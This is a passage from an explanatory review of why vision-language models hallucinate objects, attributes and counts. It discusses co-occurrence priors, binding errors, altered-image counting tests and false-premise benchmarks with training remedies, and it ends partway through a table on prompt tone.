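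These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. A caption with three earlier objects would produce such a match at most 4% of the time if inventions were spread evenly over MSCOCO's 80 categories, but they aren't. The top companion of many objects is probably a person, and models may invent people simply because people are common. Counting second and third companions as well would raise the figure. So co-occurrence could cause more or less than 20% of inventions.

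Co-occurrence affects relations as well as objects. In *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024) showed LLaVA-1.5 an image of a cat in a football kit with a ball. The model answered "yes" when asked whether a soccer player was kicking a ball, but correctly answered "no" when asked the same about a cat.

### Do early errors cause later ones?

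Zhou and colleagues suggest that invented objects appear late in the model's text because errors accumulate. The model conditions on the text it has already written, so an invented chair can lead it to add a person sitting on the chair, and then a cup in the person's hand.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found this in text-only models in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave wrong answers and justified them with false claims, yet ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%, when the claims were presented separately. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) extends the experiment to images. After a VLM had hallucinated, the researchers asked it a related question with the false statement still in the conversation. The models often answered in line with that statement,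 even when they could answer correctly without it.

But accumulated errors may not be the main reason models invent objects late in a response. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, reproduced this position effect on LLaVA-1.5 and two other models. In one experiment, they cropped each image to a central square of about a third of its area. In another, they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made the inventions appear earlier.

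One explanation is that the model runs out of objects it recognises. In a photo of a kitchen, for example, it can describe the table, cups, bottle and cat. If the caption has to continue, the model must add something else, and its prior supplies a likely object, such as a chair. Cropping the image or describing part of it in advance leaves fewer real objects to mention, so the model runs out sooner.

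The experiment with added sentences is less decisive than it seems, because those sentences serve as the caption's opening. If they count as part of the text, the inventions may come as late as before. Still, the model didn't write those sentences and they described real objects, so earlier inventions can't explain the shift. Cropping avoids the problem because it adds no text.

Zheng and colleagues also gave each image five different prompts and checked which invented objects recurred. Counting an object once for every response it appeared in, about 30% of the inventions were objects that appeared in only one response. This means that such objects made up between 46% and 68% of the distinct inventions. Many inventions still appeared under more than one prompt. The prompts were not strict rewordings, but the result suggests that a test that flags only answers that change could miss these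 inventions. If the scene and the prior both make a chair likely, the model may invent one however the user phrases the request.

### Naming several objects at once

In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) chose which objects the model had to describe. They drew red boxes around five objects in an image and asked the model to name each one from a list of 50 classes. All the objects were real, so an error here is a wrong name rather than an invented object. In one of their examples, GPT-4V recognised a whisk beside a knife when asked about it directly, but called it a fork when it had to name several objects together.

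On images outside the training set, LLaVA-13B named 42.7% of the objects correctly when asked about them one at a time and 27.6% when asked about all five at once. GPT-4o scored about 63% either way. All models did worse when the five objects belonged to different classes.

The researchers then compared LLaVA-13B's correct and incorrect answers:

| Factor | Link with errors |
|---|---|
| Variety of classes among the five objects | More errors with more variety |
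| Uncertainty over the first token of the name | More errors when uncertainty is high |
| Area covered by all objects of the same class | More errors when the area is small |
| Size of the individual object | No clear link |
| Frequency of the class in MSCOCO | Fewer errors for frequent classes |
| Distance from the centre of the image | Slightly more errors further out |
| Share of attention given to the image | Slightly more errors when the share is low |
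| Place in the sequence of five | Almost none |

The uncertainty result supports Zhou and colleagues, but the position result does not. One likely reason is that the researchers fixed the order of the objects, so the model couldn't leave the doubtful ones for the end. A list of five names is also too short to test what happens over a hundred words.

Wrong names tended to be classes that were common in the training data or appeared early in the prompt's list. A model that overuses common names will look accurate on common objects and make its mistakes on rare ones, so one bias could produce both frequency results.

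Earlier text can strongly override the image. In another test, Chen, Ma and colleagues gave LLaVA four objects of one class followed by a fifth of another, and filled in the correct names for the first four. The model nearly always repeated the earlier name for the fifth object, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. It got 23% of the same objects right when asked about them alone, and 19% when they came first. Since the earlier answers were all correct, the model was continuing a pattern in the text, not building on an earlier mistake.

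### What training contributes

Researchers have direct evidence that models carry over what they learned about particular images. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination: A Training Bias Perspective* (2025) introduces POPEv2, a test made of training images with certain objects masked. Models hallucinated more on these than on images they had not seen in training. Chen, Ma and colleagues left their images intact and found that most models did slightly better on images from the training set. Both results make sense if the model partly remembers what a picture contained, because that memory helps when the objects are still visible but leads to errors when they are masked. Retraining about 2% of the parameters to undo this bias significantly reduced hallucination.

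Training may also matter more than a model's particular design. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces answers to POPE's adversarial questions through five VLMs of different designs and finds a similar internal organisation in all of them. Suppressing the components linked to hallucination reduced it by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The paper describes these results as consistent with a structure that develops during training, but doesn't identify which part of the training is responsible.

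Three more specific explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect.

The first explanation is that instruction data contains few questions whose right answer is "no". By the loss calculation above, if nearly every "Is there a...?" in training has the answer "yes", a model can reduce its loss by saying "yes" whatever the image shows. Consistent with this explanation, LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to 76% of Wu and colleagues' questions about relations, half of which should get a "no", and to 92% when coloured boxes marked the objects. But training alone doesn't determine how often a model says "yes". When Zhou and colleagues put the first LLaVA's own uncorrected description of the image into the prompt, its rate of "yes" on one set of adversarial questions fell from 99.5% to 72.4% without retraining. A proper test of the explanation would train the same model on two datasets that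 differ only in their share of questions whose answer is "no".

Captions may also contain more detail than the encoder can resolve. Suppose a photograph is 1,344 pixels wide and a spoon in it measures 40 pixels. When the photograph is shrunk to LLaVA's 336 pixels, the spoon measures 10, less than one patch. If the training caption mentions the spoon, the model still has to raise the probability of "spoon", and the bowl beside it may be the only usable clue. That would teach the model to infer objects from others that usually appear with them. Datta and Sundararaman suggest that excessive detail in synthetic training text encourages hallucination, but they did not measure the effect. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on descriptions from LLaVA's training data, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 26.8% to 31.0%, but the share of object mentions that were invented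 stayed at about 7%. The model may only have named more objects per caption.

Finally, scoring can reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. On a yes/no test, a model that puts the chance of a chair at 60% would average 0.6 points by answering "yes" and none by answering that it can't tell. If each wrong answer lost three points, guessing would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so declining would be better. Scoring affects a model's behaviour only if developers train it on the scores or use them to choose between versions, and CHAIR favours caution because it doesn't penalise captions for leaving objects out. It is therefore unclear how much benchmark scoring has contributed to invented objects.

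## Why do models give real objects the wrong colour, number or material?

Co-occurrence can explain why a model adds a chair to a kitchen, but it is less useful for explaining why a model calls white cups red, because the cups are there and cups come in many colours. Three mechanisms could produce such attribute hallucinations. The model may attach a property to the wrong object and call the cups green because the bottle beside them is green. It may report what is typical and call a metal table wooden because most kitchen tables are wooden. Or the vision encoder may lose the detail needed to answer.

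### Properties attached to the wrong object

Jia and colleagues asked a VLM about a pair of glasses in an image that also contains a red hoodie. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, the model gave different wrong answers, including "fake" and "red". The attention map for "red" shows that attention had moved from the glasses to the hoodie. The answer "red" is a binding error, in which the model links a property to the wrong object. This single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

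The image encoder may be one cause. If CLIP recorded only a list of what an image contains (glasses, hoodie, red), no language model could work out whether the glasses or the hoodie is red. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this on computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue cylinder. They first gave CLIP a correct caption and one with the properties swapped. On three sets of images, CLIP matched the picture to the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

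They then left out the captions and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's vectors without changing the network. Each probe predicted the colour of one shape, such as the cube. With eight possible colours, the probes were right 96% of the time, even for combinations of colour and shape missing from their training data.

Random guessing would get 12%, but that baseline is too low, because a probe could get about half the answers right from an encoder that recorded "red" and "blue" without linking them to shapes. Koishigarina and colleagues built such an encoder, and probes on it reached 66%. Probes on CLIP's image vectors reached 96%, so the vectors do keep the link between object and property. The link weakens in crowded scenes, where accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

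CLIP fails with captions because of how it was trained. It learned by matching each picture to its own caption among many others, and those others rarely contain the same words in a different arrangement. Training therefore did little to make the image and text encoders represent the link between an object and its attributes in the same way. Multiplying the text vectors by a single learned matrix, with CLIP itself unchanged, raised accuracy on the simple shapes from 58% to 95%. On an attribute test with real photographs, the same method raised accuracy only from 63% to 69%, and fully retraining CLIP on swapped captions reached only 71%. The evidence that CLIP keeps the link is therefore much better for simple shapes than for ordinary photographs.

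LLaVA doesn't inherit the mismatch directly, because it doesn't use CLIP's text encoder and takes the patch vectors instead of one vector for the whole image. But its connector and language model also have to learn how the encoder represents the link between objects and their attributes, and they may not learn it well. In another experiment by Koishigarina and colleagues, a classifier had to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Using CLIP's image vectors, it was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene. They note that LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on this kind of task in earlier work. This suggests that part of the problem arises after the encoder.

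Binding also caused trouble for a larger model. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts*, gave GPT-4o a photograph and three captions, and asked which caption didn't match. The wrong caption either replaced something with an item that wasn't in the picture, or swapped two things that were. These are GPT-4o's error rates with the prompt that generally suited it best; the ranges come from changing the order of the captions:

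| Error in the caption | Objects | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 4–9% | 7–11% |
| Swapped | 29–35% | 14–21% |

Swaps were harder in both columns. This may be partly because swapped captions are harder to read correctly, since they contain the same words as the correct captions in a different order.

In the top row, performance is also slightly worse on attributes than on objects, but this comparison is rough because the two kinds of caption belong to different photographs. Asking existence, attribute and counting questions about the same images would allow a better comparison. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a set from computer-generated scenes in *VLM-UQBench*, though they did so to test measures of uncertainty.

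### Typical properties in place of the ones shown

A dog nearly always has four legs, so a model can give the right number without counting them. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models count by altering familiar images so that the usual answer became wrong. They used image generators to give 23 birds a third leg and 68 mammals a fifth, and to change the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They used code to alter flags and game boards. People checked the generated images and rejected poor ones.

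The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five commercial models took the test: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On a check with 66 unaltered images, all five got everything right. Their averages on the altered images were very different:

| What the models counted | Change to the image | Correct answers | Answers giving the usual number |
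|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | One leg added | 2% | 94% |
| Parts of a logo | Stripes, circles or other parts changed | 6% | 93% |
| Stars or stripes on a flag | One added or removed | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | One removed or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Rows and columns of a game board | One added or removed | 2% | 93% |
| Marks in one cell of a patterned grid | Cell breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

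The paper's headline accuracy of 17% includes yes/no questions about optical illusions, which a guess gets right half the time. Without them, the average is 11%. The images were not hard for people, who counted an altered animal's legs correctly 94% of the time after seeing it for two seconds, and 50% of the time after a fifth of a second.

A strong prior for four legs can outweigh the evidence in the picture, as with the chair in the kitchen. That prior helps in ordinary photographs, where a model is not penalised for recalling the number instead of counting.

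The patterned grids show that the expectation doesn't have to come from training. Vo and colleagues created the grids for the test, so no model could have memorised the right number for each cell. But more than half of the wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

Recognising the subject seems to trigger the error. Removing the background raised average accuracy across all tasks from 17% to 38%. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised it by only two points. When shown the normal and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time.

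These errors are also very stable. Over five runs, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer 93% of the time, although only 18% of their answers were right. Rewording all the questions, for example from "How many legs does this animal have?" to "Count the legs of this animal", raised the five models' average accuracy only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Individual answers could have changed more than the averages did, but a rewording test would probably miss many of these errors. By contrast, the answer about the glasses changed with the wording.

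### Retests on newer models

Vo and colleagues repeated the test on two later models. Grok-4 averaged 18%, no better than the earlier ones. GPT-5 reached 31%, mostly because it got 85% of the chess questions right, but it was right about only 5% of the altered animals.

The main test of 2026 models is *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), which uses 554 pairs of generated images. Each pair has a normal picture and a copy with the number of one part changed, such as a rabbit with four ears. Fourteen open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered questions with four possible answers. The average score was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5 had the highest model score on the normal images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones, lower than the open model Gemma-4-31B,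 which scored 64.6%.

On the altered images, 39.1% of answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave another wrong number. If the models were just bad at counting, their mistakes would be more spread out.

The average of 49.5% can't be read as progress from the 2% on animal legs, because the two tests are too different. Guessing among four answers gets 25%, but this can't be the main reason for the higher score, since accuracy was still 46.8% when the models had to supply the number themselves. Alzahrani and colleagues often made much larger edits, such as a giraffe with five heads, while Vo and colleagues added a single leg. The kind of edit also matters, since models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when a part was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, but switching it on for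 four open models raised accuracy by an average of only 3.8 points.

In this test, replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, evidently because the models recognised the subject from the picture. In the earlier experiments, however, o4-mini scored seven points lower when the question named the subject, though its score on the animals did not fall.

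Training models on unusual counts helps mainly with objects similar to those in the training images. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Gains on the other altered objects were smaller and less consistent.

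### Does the encoder lose the extra leg?

A model could also get the altered images wrong because it never receives the detail. Like the spoon in a shrunken photograph, an Audi badge may cover only a patch or two, whose vectors have to show whether it has four rings or five. An encoder trained to match pictures with captions might well represent "Audi" but not the fifth ring.

Some of the results fit this. The five commercial models got 0.4% of the car logos right and 18% of the shoe logos, which fill more of the picture. They also did slightly worse on thin bird legs than on mammal legs. But car and shoe logos differ in shape and brand as well as size. And when Vo and colleagues tripled the images' width and height, average accuracy across all tasks rose by less than three points (by six for o4-mini and by almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro).

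In LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, a linear probe on the encoder's output distinguished five-legged mammals from four-legged ones with 95% accuracy. Accuracy was 91% after the connector and 89% in the last layer of the language model. The full model was right 50% of the time, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. This suggests that information about the extra leg passes through the whole network but has no effect on the answer.

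There are two reasons for caution. The procedure makes five-legged animals by editing pictures of four-legged ones, so the probe may partly have detected traces of the editing. The small model was also weak at counting in general. It scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, even though there was no familiar animal to mislead it. The probe scored 99% on the same task.

Molmo-72B, an open model trained to point at each item before counting, got 90% of the altered animals right on the questions where it pointed, so its encoder must pass on the extra leg in most of these pictures. When it pointed on the logo questions, it got only 9% right. Lost detail is therefore a more plausible explanation for the logos than for the legs, although overlapping rings and close stripes are also harder to point at.

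Attention measurements on the newer images only modestly support the idea that models have the evidence but underuse it. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it didn't. When Alzahrani and colleagues boosted attention to those parts in the 14 open models, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. The gap between normal and altered images is 42 points, so most of it must have another cause or need a better remedy.

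### What carries over from invented objects

Priors also affect attributes, but their strength depends on the property. They are very strong for the number of a dog's legs and weak for the colour of a cup. If a model calls white cups red, a binding error or poor visual information is a better explanation than a prior. Priors could matter a good deal for materials, since most kitchen tables are wooden. But the altered-image experiments mainly test counts, so they are only indirect evidence about colour and material.

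A model can answer "Is there a hoodie?" from a list of the things in the picture, but to answer "What colour are the glasses?" it also needs binding, which means matching each colour to the right object. Good results on POPE are therefore weak evidence of how well a model identifies colours and materials, particularly in crowded scenes.

A bias towards "yes" affects answers about attributes only when the question can be answered "yes". Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions about the altered images, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" for a five-legged animal, and the models were right only 25% of the time. Either a prior for four legs or a bias towards "yes" would produce that result, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. An open question such as "How many legs?" removes the effect of the bias towards "yes".

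A model can give the wrong colour for the first object in a caption, so the idea that it runs out of real objects to mention towards the end doesn't easily explain attribute errors either.

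## How can the wording of a question put an object into the answer?

A question about an attribute can also produce an object hallucination. "What colour is the chair?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that the kitchen has a chair, and "brown" can be correct only if it does. A presupposition survives negation ("The chair isn't brown" still implies a chair), so the only way to reject it is to say that there is no chair instead of answering the question. The MMHal-Bench question about the rider of a parked motorcycle presupposes a rider in the same way.

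A question can falsely assume that an object is present or that it has a certain property. *MMOOC* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions with no valid answer, separates the two. A question about what the dog is holding has a false entity premise if there is no dog. A question has a false attribute premise if the object exists but lacks the property, action or relation the question gives it, such as a request to describe the four waterlilies in a picture of three.

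Presuppositions also mislead people. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed in 1975 that people who were asked a question presupposing an object were more likely to say later that they had seen it, even if it had been absent (described in *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

### Why a model accepts the premise

In ordinary conversation, a question about a chair is good evidence that there is one, because people seldom ask about the colour of things that aren't there. Suppose a kitchen scene favours a chair by 4 to 1, and a clear view of the floor counts against it by 40 to 1. The combined odds are 1 to 10, so an ideal model answers "no" to "Is there a chair?". If people are 50 times as likely to ask "What colour is the chair?" when there is a chair as when there isn't, that question raises the odds to 5 to 1 in favour, and the same model names a colour.

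Training can make that factor much larger than 50. *Describe, Don't Ask* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that every question in one widely reused training set about image details assumes that the thing it asks about is in the image. Training only on such questions never penalises a model for naming the colour of an absent object. Shen and colleagues replaced the questions with general requests to describe what is visible, such as the colours of small parts. They report that two Qwen3.5 models were then harder to mislead about absent objects, but they support this with examples rather than a measured rate.

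Training on human preferences may add to the effect. If raters reward answers that go along with the user, the model learns to agree, a tendency known as sycophancy. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) favour this explanation in *Tone Matters*, but they don't compare models with and without such training. Preference training can't be the whole cause, because LLaVA-1.5 had none and still accepts nearly every false premise.

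### HalluScope

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built the HalluScope benchmark to separate the effect of the question from the effects of perception and co-occurrence. It has two sets of 3,000 MSCOCO images. The candidate objects come from MSCOCO's labels in the Instances set and from an object detector in the Florence set.

Each image needs an absent object that would fit the scene. To find one, Khayatan and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would by chance:

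$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of images that contain object $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. Suppose caps appear in 2% of images, baseball bats in 3%, and both in 1%. If caps and bats occurred independently, they would appear together in 0.06% of images, so their PMI is $\ln(0.01/0.0006) \approx 2.8$. If people appear in half of all images and in every image with a bat, the PMI of person and bat is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Counting the images each object shares with a bat would instead rank people above caps.

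A candidate's score is the sum of its positive PMI values with all the objects in the picture. In one baseball scene, which contained a bat, a belt, sunglasses, a chair and a person, the highest-scoring absent object was a baseball cap. Khayatan and colleagues then picked the present object with the strongest link to the cap, which was the bat, and a random absent object, a statue. These three objects gave four questions:

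| Type | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Present object | Does the image contain a baseball bat? | Yes |
| Random absent object | Is a statue present in the image? | No |
| Plausible absent object | Does the image contain a baseball cap? | No |
| False presupposition | What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter? | There is no cap |

The existence questions end with an instruction to answer only yes or no. GPT-5 mini wrote the presupposing questions and judged the replies. These are the percentages of correct responses on the Instances set:

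| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | False presupposition rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Every model does worse when asked about the plausible object than about the random one, and worse still when the question presupposes the plausible object. The same pattern appears in the Florence set.

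### Is perception seldom to blame?

Khayatan and colleagues infer from the high scores on present and random absent objects that the models see well enough, and that hallucinations come mainly from the prompt and from learned associations. But a model could get both kinds of question right just by recognising the type of scene. The bat is in the test because it goes with the cap, so it suits a baseball game, and a statue does not. A model that recognised only "baseball" would correctly say "yes" to the bat and "no" to the statue. It would also say "yes" to the absent cap, which is the error that the researchers attribute to association.

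Plausible absent objects can also resemble objects that are in the image. Batters usually wear helmets, which look a lot like caps, and the object detector had reported a cap in this scene before a second check removed it. Some errors in the "plausible absent" column may therefore come from mistaking one object for another. The second check sent doubtful cases to Qwen2-VL-7B, which later got the best score in that column, perhaps partly because it had helped decide which objects were absent.

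The comparison between the last two columns is better evidence. Qwen2.5-VL denied the plausible object in 81.5% of the images but rejected the false presupposition in only 64.8%. So in at least 16.7% of the images, it denied the object when asked whether it was there but accepted it when the question took it for granted. For LLaVA-1.5, the figure is at least 48.3%. Poor perception probably doesn't explain these errors, because each model gave the right answer about the same object in the same image.

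Part of the drop may come from the change of task. As *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) notes, a false-premise question doesn't ask whether the object exists, so the model has to notice the false premise without a cue. It also has to give a different kind of answer from the one requested. A model can fail at this even when it would say "no" if asked directly whether the object is there.

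The scoring probably understates the problem. GPT-5 mini receives the model's reply and the object's name, but not the question, and is told to count the object as absent unless the reply mentions or clearly implies it. It could therefore score a reply of just "Nike" to the question about the logo as a rejection.

*PVFH-Bench* is a better test of perception because it uses absent objects that look like something in the picture. Wang and colleagues had a model, Qwen3.5-Plus, choose a clearly visible object and an absent look-alike for each of 258 MSCOCO photographs. One picture contains a newspaper but no magazine. The false-premise questions ask about position or size, for example whether the magazine is on the left or the right. These are the averages for ten models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off:

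| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.2% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 76.0% |
| False premise about a random absent object | 71.9% |
| False premise about the magazine | 45.2% |

(The paper's own averages differ by up to two points because they count five runs with reasoning as extra models.)

Accuracy on false-premise questions fell by 27 points when the absent object was a look-alike of something in the image instead of a random object, a larger drop than we would expect if perception were seldom to blame. Some of the drop may come from association, since newspapers and magazines also appear together. Some may come from models reading the question charitably, as a person asked about "the magazine" might assume that the speaker meant the newspaper. Even so, the result suggests that a false premise is most likely to mislead a model when something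 in the image seems to support it.

Reasoning made models worse at handling false premises about look-alikes. In the five models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, accuracy on these questions fell from 60.9% to 40.2% when reasoning was on. For Qwen3.5-Plus, it fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. But reasoning helped both Qwen3-VL models when the question only asked whether the look-alike was there, raising the 32B model's accuracy from 74.0% to 83.0%. So longer reasoning can help a model judge whether an object is there, but the model may still build on a false premise when the question supplies one.

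### Training a model to reject false premises

Khayatan and colleagues also tried to correct the fault with a training method called HalluVL-DPO. It is a version of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. One answer in each pair fits the image and the other contains a hallucination. The model itself wrote most of the answers, steered by true or false hints about what was in the picture. The training minimises

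$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})\big)\Big], \qquad r_y = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the image and question, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the original model. The value $r_y$ is positive if answer $y$ has become more likely since training began. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the good answer gains on the bad one. The weight $w$ is highest when one answer mentions an object that the other doesn't.

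They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 20,000 pairs with generated images. HalluScope has no questions that presuppose a present object, so a model that denied every premise would get full marks for rejecting false ones. CP-Bench, an older test with 750 true and 750 false premises, fills that gap. The results below are for the weighted version, with the HalluScope figures averaged over both sets:

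| Correct responses (%) | LLaVA-1.5 before | LLaVA-1.5 after | Qwen2-VL before | Qwen2-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScope: false presupposition rejected | 5.9 | 84.7 | 58.0 | 82.8 |
| HalluScope: plausible absent object | 58.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| HalluScope: present object | 94.9 | 84.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| CP-Bench: false premise rejected | 0.5 | 73.5 | 19.2 | 75.0 |
| CP-Bench: true premise accepted | 100.0 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 69.6 |

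After training, Qwen2-VL was much better at rejecting false premises, although its yes/no answers about the same kind of object hardly changed. The training changed only the language model, not the vision encoder. Both facts support the view that the encoder already supplied enough information in many of these cases.

Antidote, an earlier training method, also affected the two skills differently. With Khayatan and colleagues' best version of it, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 81.8% of false presuppositions on HalluScope, but its accuracy on plausible absent objects fell from 58.5% to 53.9%.

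But some of the improvement came from the models becoming more likely to deny things in general. After training, LLaVA-1.5 denied more objects that were present, and both models wrongly rejected over a quarter of the true premises on CP-Bench. In an experiment with 9,000 pairs that all had the highest weight, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on present objects dropped to 74.7%.

Whether this training helps overall depends on how often users ask about absent things. If accepting a false premise and rejecting a true one count as equally bad, the CP-Bench figures imply that training helps LLaVA-1.5 only when more than 27% of questions that presuppose something have a false premise, and Qwen2-VL only when more than 25% do. If 5% of these questions had false premises, training would lower LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy on this measure from 95% to about 72%.

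### When the prompt overstates a count

A false premise can also lead a model to add objects to a group that is in the image. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe more objects than the image contained, such as four waterlilies when there were three.

One study tested three open models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B, on photographs from CountBench, a counting test. Each model first answered a neutral question, "How many [objects] are there in the image?", and the study kept only the images that the model counted correctly. A second prompt then asked the model to describe the objects but overstated their number by one to five. The first number in the reply showed whether the model had corrected the prompt. Since each model had already counted the objects correctly, an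 inability to count them can't explain its errors.

When an image showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they repeated the false number from the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they repeated the false number up to 80% or 90% of the time, and the size of the overstatement hardly mattered. In response to one prompt, a model described fifty-nine cats in an image of nine.

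The likely reason is that the models were less certain of the larger counts. On the neutral question, they gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects. Above four, they gave more probability to neighbouring numbers, though the true number was still the most probable. Rudman and colleagues found a moderate correlation between these probabilities and following the prompt in two models (0.37 and 0.46), but only 0.10 in LLaVA-OneVision. At least in the first two, a false premise seems to have more influence when the visual evidence is weak, as it did with resemblance in *PVFH-Bench*.

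They also looked for the attention heads that carry the false number into the answer. They disabled one head at a time, by replacing its output at every token with its average over all tokens, and counted how often the reply switched to the true number. They then disabled the most effective heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models:

| Replies to the overstated prompt (%) | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
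|---|---|---|---|
| False number, all heads active | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| False number, copying heads disabled | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| True number, all heads active | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| True number, copying heads disabled | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

The paper's summary gives the reduction in copying as "at least 40%", meaning percentage points. The relative reduction was 84% to 97%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced copying by at most six percentage points.

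Many of the copying heads are in the first layers of the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but share a language model, Qwen2, and their two most effective heads are the same. This suggests that the copying comes mostly from the language model.

The same heads also affect answers about colour. When the prompt gave an object the wrong colour, as in "Describe the purple banana", LLaVA-OneVision accepted the colour 99% of the time with all heads active and 5% with the copying heads disabled. The rate fell from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Disabling the heads changed accuracy on POPE by no more than one point. Copying a premise and wrongly confirming an object therefore seem to depend on partly different components, at least in models of this size.

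### Pressure to answer

The tone of a prompt can add pressure to a false premise. Hong and colleagues tested this on 600 generated images in which the requested detail was missing or unreadable, such as the name on a blurred badge or the time on a clock with no readable display. They wrote five prompts of increasing force for each image. For a badge, the mildest asked whether the name was clearly visible, yes or no. The next asked the model to "attempt to transcribe" it, and the harshest demanded the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Human annotators judged whether MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B had made up an answer.

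In all three models, invented answers rose sharply between the mildest prompt and the next. The mildest prompt asks whether the name is visible, while every later one assumes that the model can read it. Tone probably has little to do with the jump, because the second prompt is still polite. The change in assumption also means that the two prompts are different questions rather than rewordings of the same one. True rewordings can share a false premise and all get the same invented answer.

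After that jump, more forceful wording did not always lead to more inventions. Qwen3-VL's rate fell at the third level, Qwen2-VL's at the fourth and MiniCPM's at the fifth. Hong and colleagues suggest that aggressive wording triggers refusals learned in safety training. Such a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected the problem. In one example, a model responded to the harshest prompt by declining to reveal the name on the badge for privacy reasons, which still presupposes that the name was readable.

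Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, extended the test to 800 images and nine open models. They added scenes that suggest an absent object, such as a speaker at a podium with no microphone. These are the shares of responses with an invented answer for some of the models:

| Model | Mildest prompt | Harshest prompt |
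|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 37.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.5% | 0.1% |

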